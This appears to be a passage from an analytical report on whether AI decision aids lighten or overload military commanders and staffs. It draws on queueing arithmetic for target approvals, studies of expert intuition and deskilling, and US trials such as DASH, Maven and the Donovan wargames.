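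However, armies are under pressure to make headquarters smaller, partly because large ones are easy to find. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that American formations must expect enemies to track them in real time and hunt them with autonomous systems. Matei and Reed say that bloated staffs have made headquarters vulnerable in the war in Ukraine. Storr argues in *The changing character of command* that oversized Western headquarters also take too long to produce orders, and that those orders are too long and complex. He would have individuals do more of the planning and deciding, which makes the capacity of one officer more important again.

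AI could make a smaller staff possible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. An army can use that gain to lighten everyone's load or to cut staff, but it can't use all of it for both. For example, an imaginary headquarters has 200 staff officers who read 4,000 reports a day, and it gets software that merges those reports into 1,000.

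| | Reports a day | Staff officers | Reports for each officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
| With AI and the same staff | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| With AI and a quarter of the staff | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Smaller staff when the software fails | 4,000 | 50 | 80 |

Cutting the staff may be sensible, since a smaller staff is harder to find and each officer is only as busy as before. But if the network were jammed or the software failed, each officer would have four times the original load. *The Machine Staff* recognises this danger and recommends shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information, while mostly preserving the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. It also proposes that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first, since a staff without spare people and expertise may break down under the stress of combat.

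Existing organisations may also be poor at using what AI gives them. According to *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026), many US Army units are not built to use the additional data that the service wants them to use. A big staff can also create its own work. *Entering the war machine* (Sjøgren, 2025), a study of a multinational NATO headquarters, describes staff who concentrate on "feeding the beast", or keeping the process supplied with products, at the expense of creative thinking. Such a staff could use a language model to write more briefings instead of better ones.

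A general's reading speed is still a poor measure of how much information the system can handle. This organisation argument works best for problems that other people can solve and bring back as a short recommendation. It works less well for decisions that law or policy reserves for the commander, because extra staff officers cannot make them.

### Experience tells officers what to ignore

An expert can often see what matters in a situation without studying all of it. A radiologist may diagnose a disease from an X-ray in a moment, and a Go champion may see the next move straight away. If senior officers have the same kind of skill in war, they can ignore most of the data without harm, and more data should trouble them much less than it would a novice.

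The psychologist Gary Klein found this kind of thinking among fire commanders. They rarely compared options. They recognised a fire as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually worked, and imagined how it would go. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or tried another. A general who decides this way needs the few facts that identify the situation, and perhaps a few more to check for problems, but not a ranking of 20 courses of action.

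Karina Vold, of the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, applies research on expert intuition to military commanders in a Cambridge University Press article about decisions to go to war. She argues that intuition is unavoidable and essential when people face high stakes and uncertainty, and that AI should sharpen it instead of overriding it. She suggests three ways to do this:

- Software could weigh terrain, weather, civilians and the forces on each side, and rank the possible courses of action so that the staff develop fewer of them. A US Army handbook that she quotes already lets a commander who is very short of time order the staff to develop only one, often chosen by intuition.
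- Predictions and diagrams could help a commander picture the battlefield and imagine how a manoeuvre might unfold.
- Watches or rings that monitor heart rate and sleep could warn commanders that they are too tired to think clearly. The same handbook says that commanders start to leave out important guidance as an operation goes on, because of fatigue, lack of sleep and shortage of time.

Vold sets out possible benefits of AI decision aids, leaves readers to weigh them against the risks, and declines to endorse using the tools. She does not say that officers can cope with the tools' output. Her point about fatigue counts against relying on experience alone, since experienced officers need sleep as much as anyone else.

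Vold may also be too optimistic about the data. She expects information about a country's own forces to be accurate and easy to obtain, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say it was the hardest information to get in the two cases they studied, because individual units keep it in spreadsheets and slides. Software that ranked courses of action without data on which pilots were qualified to fire a missile could lead a commander towards a plan that nobody could carry out.

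Vold relies on Sjøgren's 30 interviews for evidence about how commanders decide. The interviewees are much closer to senior officers than students or drone operators are. The commanders among them said that they made the key decisions by professional judgement. They found formal planning useful but limited, and saw a need for surprise, creativity and risk. The interviews are good evidence that commanders trust their judgement, but they cannot show how often it was right. Sjøgren also did not set out to test how well commanders judge when they receive large amounts of AI output.

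Whether to trust an officer's intuition depends on how the officer acquired it. Klein worked on this question with Daniel Kahneman, who was known for his research on the errors that intuition causes. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition is reliable only when the environment contains dependable clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Confidence is a poor guide to reliability, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

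Kahneman and Klein thought warfare could meet the first condition. They named it, along with poker, as an activity that is very uncertain but still has dependable clues, so better moves improve the chances of success. The second condition is harder for a general to meet. A poker player may play hundreds of hands in a week and see how each one ends, but a general may command a corps in one war, wait weeks for the result of a decision, and never find out whether the alternative would have gone better.

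Senior officers' intuition is therefore likely to be good on some subjects and poor on others. An officer who has watched dozens of brigades move by road should reliably sense when a timetable is unrealistic, but has had few chances to learn how a foreign leader reacts to an attack on the capital. Experience also does not remove the limits of attention. In the TADMUS simulations, experienced naval officers made ordinary errors of memory even on familiar equipment.

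AI also changes the clues officers use to judge whether information is reliable. After 30 years of briefings, an officer may notice when a captain hesitates over a number or avoids naming a source, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Officers could learn new warning signs, but only if they use the tools often and somebody tells them promptly which summaries were wrong. Even generals with a great deal of war experience will have seen almost none of a tool's mistakes if they first use it in a crisis.

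### Armies have faced overload before

People have complained about too much information since the telegraph spread in the mid-nineteenth century, according to GCHQ's essay for about:intel. At Bletchley Park in the 1940s, the growth of wartime radio traffic drove many of the codebreakers' inventions. GCHQ recalls similar conversations at the start of the digital revolution in the 1990s, and suspects that its successors will still be having them throughout the next century. This history is the basis for the precedent argument, which holds that armed forces will adapt to AI as they adapted to earlier technologies.

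Alexander gives a more recent military example. In Iraq, intercepted intelligence took 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to find a target. Operators and engineers redesigned the process together and cut the delay to about a minute. As at Bletchley, people sped up the work by changing the machinery and the organisation around them, which suggests that what an unaided officer can handle in an old headquarters is a poor guide to what officers could handle in a new one.

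GCHQ's own claim is modest and concerns intelligence agencies rather than commanders. GCHQ says that AI will be central to the response, but that even good AI will not supply the leadership or imagination needed to find a way through the confusion. It also suggests that what people call information overload is often the strain of constantly adapting to new technology and social change, not simply the volume of data. If so, the precedent of the telegraph is less reassuring than it looks, because earlier generations had decades to get used to it, while officers now have to learn new AI tools every few months.

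An army's survival is also weak evidence that its commanders were coping with the volume of information, because an army can survive terrible decisions, especially if its enemy makes worse ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Napoleon's invasion of Russia, the Gallipoli campaign, NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and observe that mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous processes. These cases do not show that information overload was to blame. Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia, but Britain and the United States still had armed forces able to fight after their mistakes.

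Adaptation can also be slow. In 2006 the Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review, a regular statement of defence strategy, called for common data standards so that the armed forces could share information. Twenty years later, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the military is much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of its own forces, but has made relatively little progress with more mundane information, such as ammunition stocks, available trucks and pilots' qualifications. An AI decision aid that plans operations needs all of this information.

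AI decision aids also differ from the telegraph because they can produce proposals themselves, while the telegraph carried messages that a limited number of people had to write. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool meant to produce proposals almost continuously. AFCEA (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that American forces carried out 13,000 fire missions in 38 days against Iran. Faster reading and better summaries solved much of the overload that the telegraph caused, but a proposal to strike a target also needs somebody with the authority to approve or reject it.

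## Why do other experts say the load will outgrow them?

Other experts expect AI decision aids to produce more than senior officers can handle. Some argue that when predictions are easy to produce, the need for human judgement grows while the supply stays scarce. Others say faster tools give officers more options and targets to approve. Both arguments concern volume, so adding officers or sending them fewer decisions would help. A further argument is that officers will lose the skill to question a machine once they stop doing its work themselves. This is a problem of trust, and it would affect even a general who read one AI summary a day. Checking AI output is difficult because of both trust and volume, since an officer who can't trust a tool spends longer on each item, and the total time grows with the number of items.

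### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) apply an idea from economics to command. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a building contains a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, when predictions become easier to produce, the demand for judgement rises, because somebody has to decide which predictions are worth acting on.

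Suppose software puts the chance that a building contains a launcher at p. Let G be the value of destroying a launcher, and H the harm of hitting the building if there is no launcher inside. In this simple version, a strike does more good than harm on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (G + H)

If the commander thinks the harm matters three times as much as the gain, p must be above 75 per cent to justify the strike, but if the harm matters nine times as much, p must be above 90 per cent. A prediction of 80 per cent therefore justifies the strike only in the first case. Better software can improve the estimate of p, but how much the gain and the harm matter depends on what the commander and the government value. A headquarters that goes from ten such predictions a day to 1,000 may therefore have to make 1,000 judgements a day instead of ten.

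Goldfarb and Lindsay see a similar pattern in earlier military technology. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit targets precisely, but made those forces more complicated to command. Better surveillance brought larger headquarters and more highly educated personnel. They expect the effect of AI to vary with how much data a task offers and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
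|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Most of a general's important decisions belong in the lower row. But Goldfarb and Lindsay expect many of the extra judgements to fall on junior personnel, and they do not estimate how many would reach a general. They also think machine learning could help armed forces cope with the information overload that surveillance has created.

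They also don't assume that AI will speed up war. An enemy who faces good predictions has reason to change the problem, for example by using new tactics, planting false data or presenting targets that are morally harder to attack. Wars could therefore become longer and less decisive. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they again expect uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy. A general in such a war might have plenty of time for each judgement but still find it harder than before.

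### Setting judgements in advance

Goldfarb and Lindsay offer one reply themselves, which is that one judgement covers many cases if a commander can state precisely when to take an action. The commander in the example could set a threshold of 75 per cent for isolated military buildings, and nobody would need to weigh G against H for each one. This would give the commander more control as well as less work.

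In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) would build much more of a commander's guidance into software. They think that asking a person to approve only the final strike brings them in too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets. Asking for approval at every step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. The fuller version in Breaking Defense (2026) separates guidance that changes slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, from responses to local conditions, which have to change quickly.

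NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, has a similar plan to feed rules of engagement, commander's intent and legal thresholds to an automated targeting system. It expects the system to let smaller staffs track and validate more targets. If NATO uses the time saved both to cut staff and to handle more targets, little may remain for closer checking.

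Some judgements are difficult to set in advance. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* gives the example of an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is also in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A threshold for p would not settle the second question, because the harm now includes the collapse of talks that whoever set the threshold may never have heard of.

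A rule could refer unusual cases to a general, but only if something in the data marks them as unusual. If the talks are secret, the software may treat the compound like any other. The general would then have less to approve, but would also lose the chance to stop a disastrous strike.

Delegating judgements avoids some of this, because a colonel can notice things that no rule covers. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that senior commanders must reconsider how they distribute authority as AI gives them access to far more data. But Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that spreading judgement widely gives more people the power to block a decision and makes it harder to say who is responsible. A general who hands over 50 decisions may spend part of the time saved settling disagreements between the people who now make them.

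### The arithmetic of approval

After Dynamic Front, Carpenter set out the US Army's goal of handling 1,500 targets a day, as reported in Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026). At that rate, approvals could add up quickly. His words do not mean that anyone has to approve all 1,500, and some would probably never lead to a strike, so counting an approval for every target gives an upper limit.

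One approver who never slept would have 57.6 seconds for each target. A ten-minute check of each would take 250 officer-hours a day, which is the work of about 21 officers on 12-hour shifts. The load on the officers who are on duty at any moment is

load = arrival rate × checking time ÷ number of approvers

At 1,500 targets a day, 62.5 arrive every hour. Each takes ten minutes to check, so the work would keep 10.4 approvers permanently busy. With ten on duty, the load is 104 per cent of their capacity and the backlog grows until the shift ends, whereas with 11 it is 95 per cent.

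A load of 95 per cent sounds manageable, but it can cause long delays. If a request arrived exactly every ten minutes and every check took exactly ten minutes, one approver could work at full load without a queue. Real requests come in bunches, and some checks take much longer than others. An approver who has nothing to do at noon can't save those minutes for a rush at one o'clock. The simplest standard model of a queue assumes random arrivals, variable checking times and one approver who takes requests in order. The average wait before a check begins is then

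wait = checking time × load ÷ (1 − load)

| Requests an hour for one approver | Load | Average wait before a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |

Raising the load from 5.4 to 5.7 requests an hour adds only about seven requests a day but more than doubles the wait. At full load, the queue has no stable average length and tends to keep growing.

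Waits are much shorter when approvers share one queue, because a slow case holds up only one of them. With 62.5 targets an hour, the same kind of model gives an average wait of about 14 minutes with 11 approvers on duty, and between three and four minutes with 12. The 21 officers in the simple calculation therefore leave almost no margin, while 24 officers in two shifts of 12 could comfortably handle an ordinary day.

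A surge would still create a backlog. If the arrival rate doubled for an hour, 12 approvers would finish 72 of the 125 new requests and have 53 left over. They would then need between five and six hours to catch up. Eleven approvers would need about 17 hours.

Generals would see only the cases that the rules refer to them. If the rules refer 2 per cent of the 1,500, a general gets 30 a day. At ten minutes each, these would take up all five hours that the imaginary corps commander had for reading and deciding. If the rules refer 5 per cent, the general gets 75, which would take 12 and a half hours. A small change in the rules can therefore affect a general's workload more than a large change in what the sensors detect.

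War on the Rocks does a similar calculation for the war between the United States and Iran. A thousand strikes in 24 hours would leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This assumes the decisions come one after another on the day of the strikes. But an attacker can prepare the first day's targets weeks earlier and share the approvals among several people, so 86 seconds is probably a poor estimate of how long anyone had. The figure is more relevant to targets that appear during the fighting.

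The number of targets could also grow much faster than the number of officers. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If each check took ten minutes, checking 5,000 targets a day would require about 70 officers working 12-hour shifts. Finding targets faster doesn't shorten the checks unless the software also makes checking easier.

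In a real headquarters, the queue might never appear, because approvers can keep up by checking less. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged the targets. One targeter's experience can't show how common this is, but it suggests that short waiting times are poor evidence of coping, since an officer who approves everything immediately has no queue.

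Armed forces can also stop requiring approval for every action. Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* distinguishes a human "in the loop", who validates each action, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and notes that a fast pace tends to favour supervision. Supervision removes the queue of approvals, but it also means that when the supervisor is busy, a strike can go ahead without anyone having looked at it, instead of waiting for approval.

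### Why AI output can be hard to check

Peter Schwartz, an engineer at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, warned an Army conference that AI could make commanders' work harder. In *Commanders Could be Overwhelmed by AI*, published by the Association of the United States Army, he says commanders already carry a heavy mental burden, and that information produced with AI "can be harder for an end user" because the results may be confusing or unexpected. If a patrol reports 12 tanks in a wood, an officer can call the patrol and ask how well they could see. But there may be nobody who can explain a threat score of 0.8 that software gave the wood after combining dozens of feeds.

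A tool saves time only if checking its output is quicker than doing the work without it. Suppose a staff officer needs an hour to write a summary of enemy movements. Software drafts one in seconds, the officer checks it in 20 minutes, and one draft in ten is so bad that the officer has to start again. The average time falls to 26 minutes. If the draft does not cite its sources, the check might take 50 minutes. If the officer also had to redo one draft in five, the average would be 62 minutes, slightly longer than without the software.

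A team of colonels and lieutenant colonels at the US Army War College has tried to make checking easier. In the college's online journal, War Room (2026), they say there is too much data and too little time for people to make sense of it. In their tests, even the most advanced language models invented facts, mixed official doctrine with commentary and described Army processes wrongly but confidently. They propose "axiomatic AI", which would retrieve facts from trusted sources, such as manuals and logistics databases, and apply formal logic to them.

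This should help with questions such as how much ammunition a brigade has, because an officer could trace the answer to a record. But the record may be out of date, and the team found that security controls and policies keep planners from much of the data they need. Formal logic also can't work out an enemy's intentions from a manual. The team also criticized existing headquarters, where staff officers in a hurry make arbitrary choices about what to leave out and the commander gets a polished product that hides those choices. AI output therefore needs to be easier to check than an ordinary staff briefing, even if it is still hard to check.

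Approvers could also do less checking if tests showed that the software was reliable. Suppose tests show that they can safely give one target in ten a full ten-minute check and the rest a one-minute look. The average check would fall to 1.9 minutes, and 1,500 targets a day would need four officers on 12-hour shifts instead of 21. But if the software is wrong about 2 per cent of targets and a quick look catches half of the errors, 13 or 14 mistakes a day would still pass the quick checks, and somebody would have to judge whether that is acceptable.

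CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, partly because analysts can validate AI labels in the same interface. The interface does make a careful check faster, but it can't ensure that people check carefully when they have thousands of targets to review. Schwartz recommends evaluating how people might use the output instead of testing the system in isolation, which would help to show whether they check carefully under that load.

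Reliability is also much easier to measure for what Pfaff calls puzzles, such as labelling a vehicle, than for mysteries, such as what the enemy intends. An army can score thousands of labels, but it can't score a new plan before someone has carried it out. When officers can't test the output, they tend to trust whatever agrees with their experience, which can reinforce their biases. This seriously limits the reply, because senior officers spend more of their time on plans and intentions than on vehicle labels.

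War on the Rocks acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. It proposes using AI as a "live red team" that constantly challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. In its example of the compound, such a system might warn that a coalition partner would object to a strike near the cultural site. This would work best if the second system made different mistakes from the first. If both used the same data, both might miss the ceasefire talks. The second system's output would also add to what the commander has to read.

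*Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. This is sensible if the system stays reliable and the situation stays the same, but dangerous if the enemy changes tactics after a month in which every check confirmed that the software was right. More approvers would not solve this problem, because all of them could have learned to trust the software too much.

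### Losing the skill to question the picture

Officers may eventually become less able to check AI output as well as less willing. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, start from what the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. They argue that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgement, and that AI threatens it in three ways:

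- Officers who repeatedly defer to software stop exercising their own judgement.
- When everyone uses similar models, fewer people are likely to notice something that the models miss.
- Designers build political and ethical choices into the software, where commanders may not see them.

Officers who repeatedly defer to AI may lose practice at interpreting reports themselves. A major who spends years piecing together the enemy's position from scattered reports learns that fuel convoys often move before an attack, that some units exaggerate and that a quiet sector can be a bad sign. One who always receives a finished picture may learn much less about how to notice when information is missing. Fifteen years later, as a general, that officer could find an AI summary perfectly clear and not know what to ask about it.

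Today's generals learned their trade before these tools existed, so experiments on them could miss the problem. It would show up first among junior officers, which is one reason studies of junior officers may still be relevant to the future of high command.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's case is largely theoretical. It fits Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that reliable intuition needs practice with quick, clear feedback. But that conclusion also limits the argument, because assembling a picture by hand teaches an officer little if nobody finds out whether the picture was right. Much staff work is also copying figures between systems and formatting slides, which an officer could give up without losing any judgement. The Atlantic Council treats deskilling as a risk people already run as they delegate more tasks to machines, but this is weaker evidence than a measured loss of skill among commanders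 would be.

Pfaff is more hopeful about how AI will affect officers' thinking. He treats a headquarters as a system in which thinking depends on people, software, data and procedures together, much as a pilot relies on a checklist to fly safely. AI shifts more of the sorting and matching to machines, which leaves people to judge what the information means and how much risk to accept.

In his main example, sensors detect armoured vehicles spread out in a valley:

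1. Software flags the formation as odd, because the vehicles are too widely spaced for defence and too irregular for an attack.
2. Soldiers suggest explanations. The formation could be a feint, or it could be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences.
3. They adjust the software to look for evidence that would support either explanation, such as radio signals or supply vehicles.
4. The software also searches earlier reports for a precedent, and updates its assessment as new data arrive.

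In the older process, separate staff sections would have compared the sightings, signals and supply movements by hand, and might have missed the oddity or understood it too late. Pfaff admits that he exaggerates the old process's flaws to sharpen the contrast. The new process relies on abduction, finding a plausible explanation for a surprising observation and then testing it.

The system connects three layers of data. The foundational layer covers things that change slowly, such as terrain, supply networks and policy. The contextual layer helps commanders understand the operation as a whole, and the situational layer contains live information from sensors and weapons. A general who wonders why the vehicles are in the valley needs all three, because the answer may depend on a road, the enemy's wider plan and a radio signal from ten minutes ago.

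Pfaff would judge such a system by how well it fits the situation. It should make the battlefield easier to understand, help people form plausible explanations and improve their decisions through feedback. In his view, adapting faster than the enemy matters more than deciding faster. He warns that AI can distort understanding if the model is brittle, the data are biased or the staff treat a probability as a certainty.

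If Pfaff is right about how the work changes, armies could train officers to form and test explanations rather than to compile the picture. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also believe training can help, and they want military academies to make officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions, practise challenging one another's conclusions, record possible biases and keep methods that work without computers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether officers who have never had to assemble a picture can learn to interpret one well.

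Pfaff's valley example partly supports both sides. The soldiers do more interesting work than copying reports between systems. But they can suggest hidden air defences as an explanation only because they already know how an army protects its air defences, and some of that knowledge may come from years of assembling pictures by hand. Pfaff also expects some systems to generate candidate explanations themselves. Officers who used those systems could lose practice at suggesting explanations too, unless they regularly had to produce their own before seeing the machine's. That exercise would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save, and an army that had already cut its staff would have fewer people to spare for it.

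## Do AI tools lighten the work of commanders and staffs in trials?

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that compared people with AI planning tools. Each experiment brought battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks, to Las Vegas for about two weeks. Teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, wrote software for one step of the battle managers' job and tested it with them in a simulated air war. The participants named in published accounts were lieutenants, captains and enlisted airmen, so DASH is evidence about the junior people who prepare options, not the generals who choose between them.

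| Experiment | Task | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out what can be done about a target or a unit in need of help | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a plan with all its supporting forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans usable | Under a minute, 97% of plans usable for the best tool |

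### Ten plans in eight seconds

Only the DASH 1 speed figure covers the person and the tool together. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, explains that the battle managers first played a scenario with their existing equipment, then similar scenarios with the new software. Because everyone used the software second, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is very unlikely to have made people seven times faster.

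The eight seconds in DASH 2 is the time the software took to write its plans, and doesn't include time for anyone to read them. Major General Robert Claude, who gave the figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), said not all the plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. To spot that error, someone would have to know the weapon and check the forecast.

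The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* nevertheless rated the software about as accurate as humans. Both accounts may be right, because the human planners also made mistakes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the humans' plans were usable in DASH 3, where the problems were harder.

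In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, gave several reasons for that low score. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including statistics on missiles and jammers, and often forgot or misremembered them, much as experienced naval officers had confused tracks in the TADMUS simulations.

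The software received the same 20 pages and retained all of them. But the company with the best tool had first standardised all the data and reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them. Comparing the best of several tools with a typical human result also favours the software. An air force would buy the best tool, but it should first check that the tool performs as well on new problems.

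The way DASH 3 handled weather may also have helped the tools. Weather had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include it, and the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

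DASH 3 still makes a good case for using software as a memory aid. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A crew that starts from such a draft has less to remember, provided that somebody can identify what is missing from it.

### Did the extra options help?

During a one-hour run of DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Battle managers did not have to read them all, which would have taken 50 minutes per problem at ten seconds a solution. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how the software copied each new task, ranked the available weapons and often gave reasons for the ranking. The battle manager then chose from the list.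 One airman said this process took about ten minutes without the software.

A good ranking can make 300 options as easy to handle as three, but the top-ranked options may all share the same mistake. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. If errors were independent, the chance that its top three were all invalid would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 per cent. But software that ignores cloud makes that error in every plan, so it could easily put three infrared-guided weapons at the top on a cloudy day.

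Checking the software's plans also reduces the time saved. The human planners in DASH 2 took about 16 minutes to write three plans. If a battle manager needed two minutes to check each of the software's ten plans, checking them all would take 20 minutes, longer than writing three by hand. Checking only the three top-ranked plans would take six minutes and save about ten minutes, but the other seven plans would then be useful only if the ranking was good.

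Some participants found that the lists widened their thinking. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he was least able to check the suggestions that added most to his own ideas.

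In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of these functions in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool identified possible actions, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third built the full courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now complete five or six. This is one officer's account, the Air Force was still analysing the data, and some of the gain may again come from practice.

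If the gain holds up, someone has to decide on the additional work. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Ohlund explains that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and has to "package the options for the general". He wants software to do this packaging and give the right commander a better set of options faster.

Suppose ten crews each complete one task an hour, and one task in five needs a general's decision. The general then has two decisions to make each hour, which take 20 minutes in total if each takes ten. If every crew completes five or six tasks an hour, the general has 10 to 12 decisions, which would require 100 to 120 minutes of work every hour. This happens only if enough tasks are waiting. If the enemy creates only ten tasks an hour, the crews finish early and the general still has two decisions to make, perhaps with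 better options for each.

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted DASH, saw signs of this growth. He said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that "the number of decisions available is great" and that they come faster and faster. He meant this as a success, and it is one for a crew short of ideas, but it could leave the general in the example less time for each decision.

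### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The XVIII Airborne Corps comparison appears to show a much larger saving. The corps's targeting cell, with about 20 staff, used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that specialised in urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Probasco, many people regard the older cell as the most efficient in American military history.

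This measures how many people a given amount of targeting requires. Suppose the older and newer cells each send the commander 50 strikes a day for approval. The newer cell has a hundredth of the staff, but the commander still has to consider 50 strikes. The commander's load falls only if there are fewer requests or they are easier to judge, and it rises if the corps uses its new speed to find more targets.

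The comparison also doesn't show whether the 20 people had an easier job. Each covered about 100 times as many targets as a member of the old cell, while software did much of the work of searching, sorting and passing on requests. Whether that is more tiring depends on how much checking they still had to do.

Probasco's team wanted to learn how the corps had built the system, not to test it. They interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps developed Maven in exercises that ended with units firing at practice targets. Satellites, networks and ordinary software had also improved since 2003, so AI alone can't explain the improvement.

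The number 20 also leaves out the people who kept the software working. At least 21 companies helped develop it, in 90-day cycles. Once, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. A headquarters at war would need the same help, or its own staff who could do the work.

Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, argue that an army cannot replace many people with a few unless those few think and organise themselves differently. They say that AI redistributes mental work and that leaders need to know who will take it on. The 20-person cell shows that far fewer people can run a targeting process, but not how much harder the commander has to think.

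The Army has also reported output from its newer trials. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a system that gives soldiers and headquarters shared data and applications, some of which use AI. About 8,900 people took part when the 4th Infantry Division tested it in the California desert in July 2026. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*, the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, reported a 60 per cent increase in the volume of fires and a processing time of under four minutes per target.

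Faster processing should shorten the wait for each strike. But if the same share of strikes needed a commander's approval, 60 per cent more fires would mean 60 per cent more approvals. If the approver had been busy half the time before the increase, the average wait for the approver would quadruple, according to the queueing arithmetic for approvals.

### Wargames with Donovan

The US Army War College has looked more closely at how AI affects planners' thinking. It used Donovan, a language-model system from the company Scale AI, in several wargames in 2025. After a week-long classified game in May, Wilcox and Pfaff reported that Donovan could not do calculations, reason about positions on a map or remember earlier exchanges unless its users managed it carefully. When staff officers asked how long a unit would take to move, it guessed instead of calculating the answer.

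A wrong movement time can be hard to spot. If a 12-kilometre column of vehicles travels 96 kilometres at 24 kilometres an hour, the first vehicle arrives after four hours and the last one half an hour later. Software that gives the movement time as four hours has left out the tail of the column, but a staff officer has to redo the calculation to notice. A commander who reads the figure in a finished plan has no obvious reason to question it.

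These were faults of one product in 2025. Giving a language model a calculator and mapping software would fix many of them, so the game is a poor guide to the best tools of late 2026. But the faults lasted longer than necessary because the programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay for further development.

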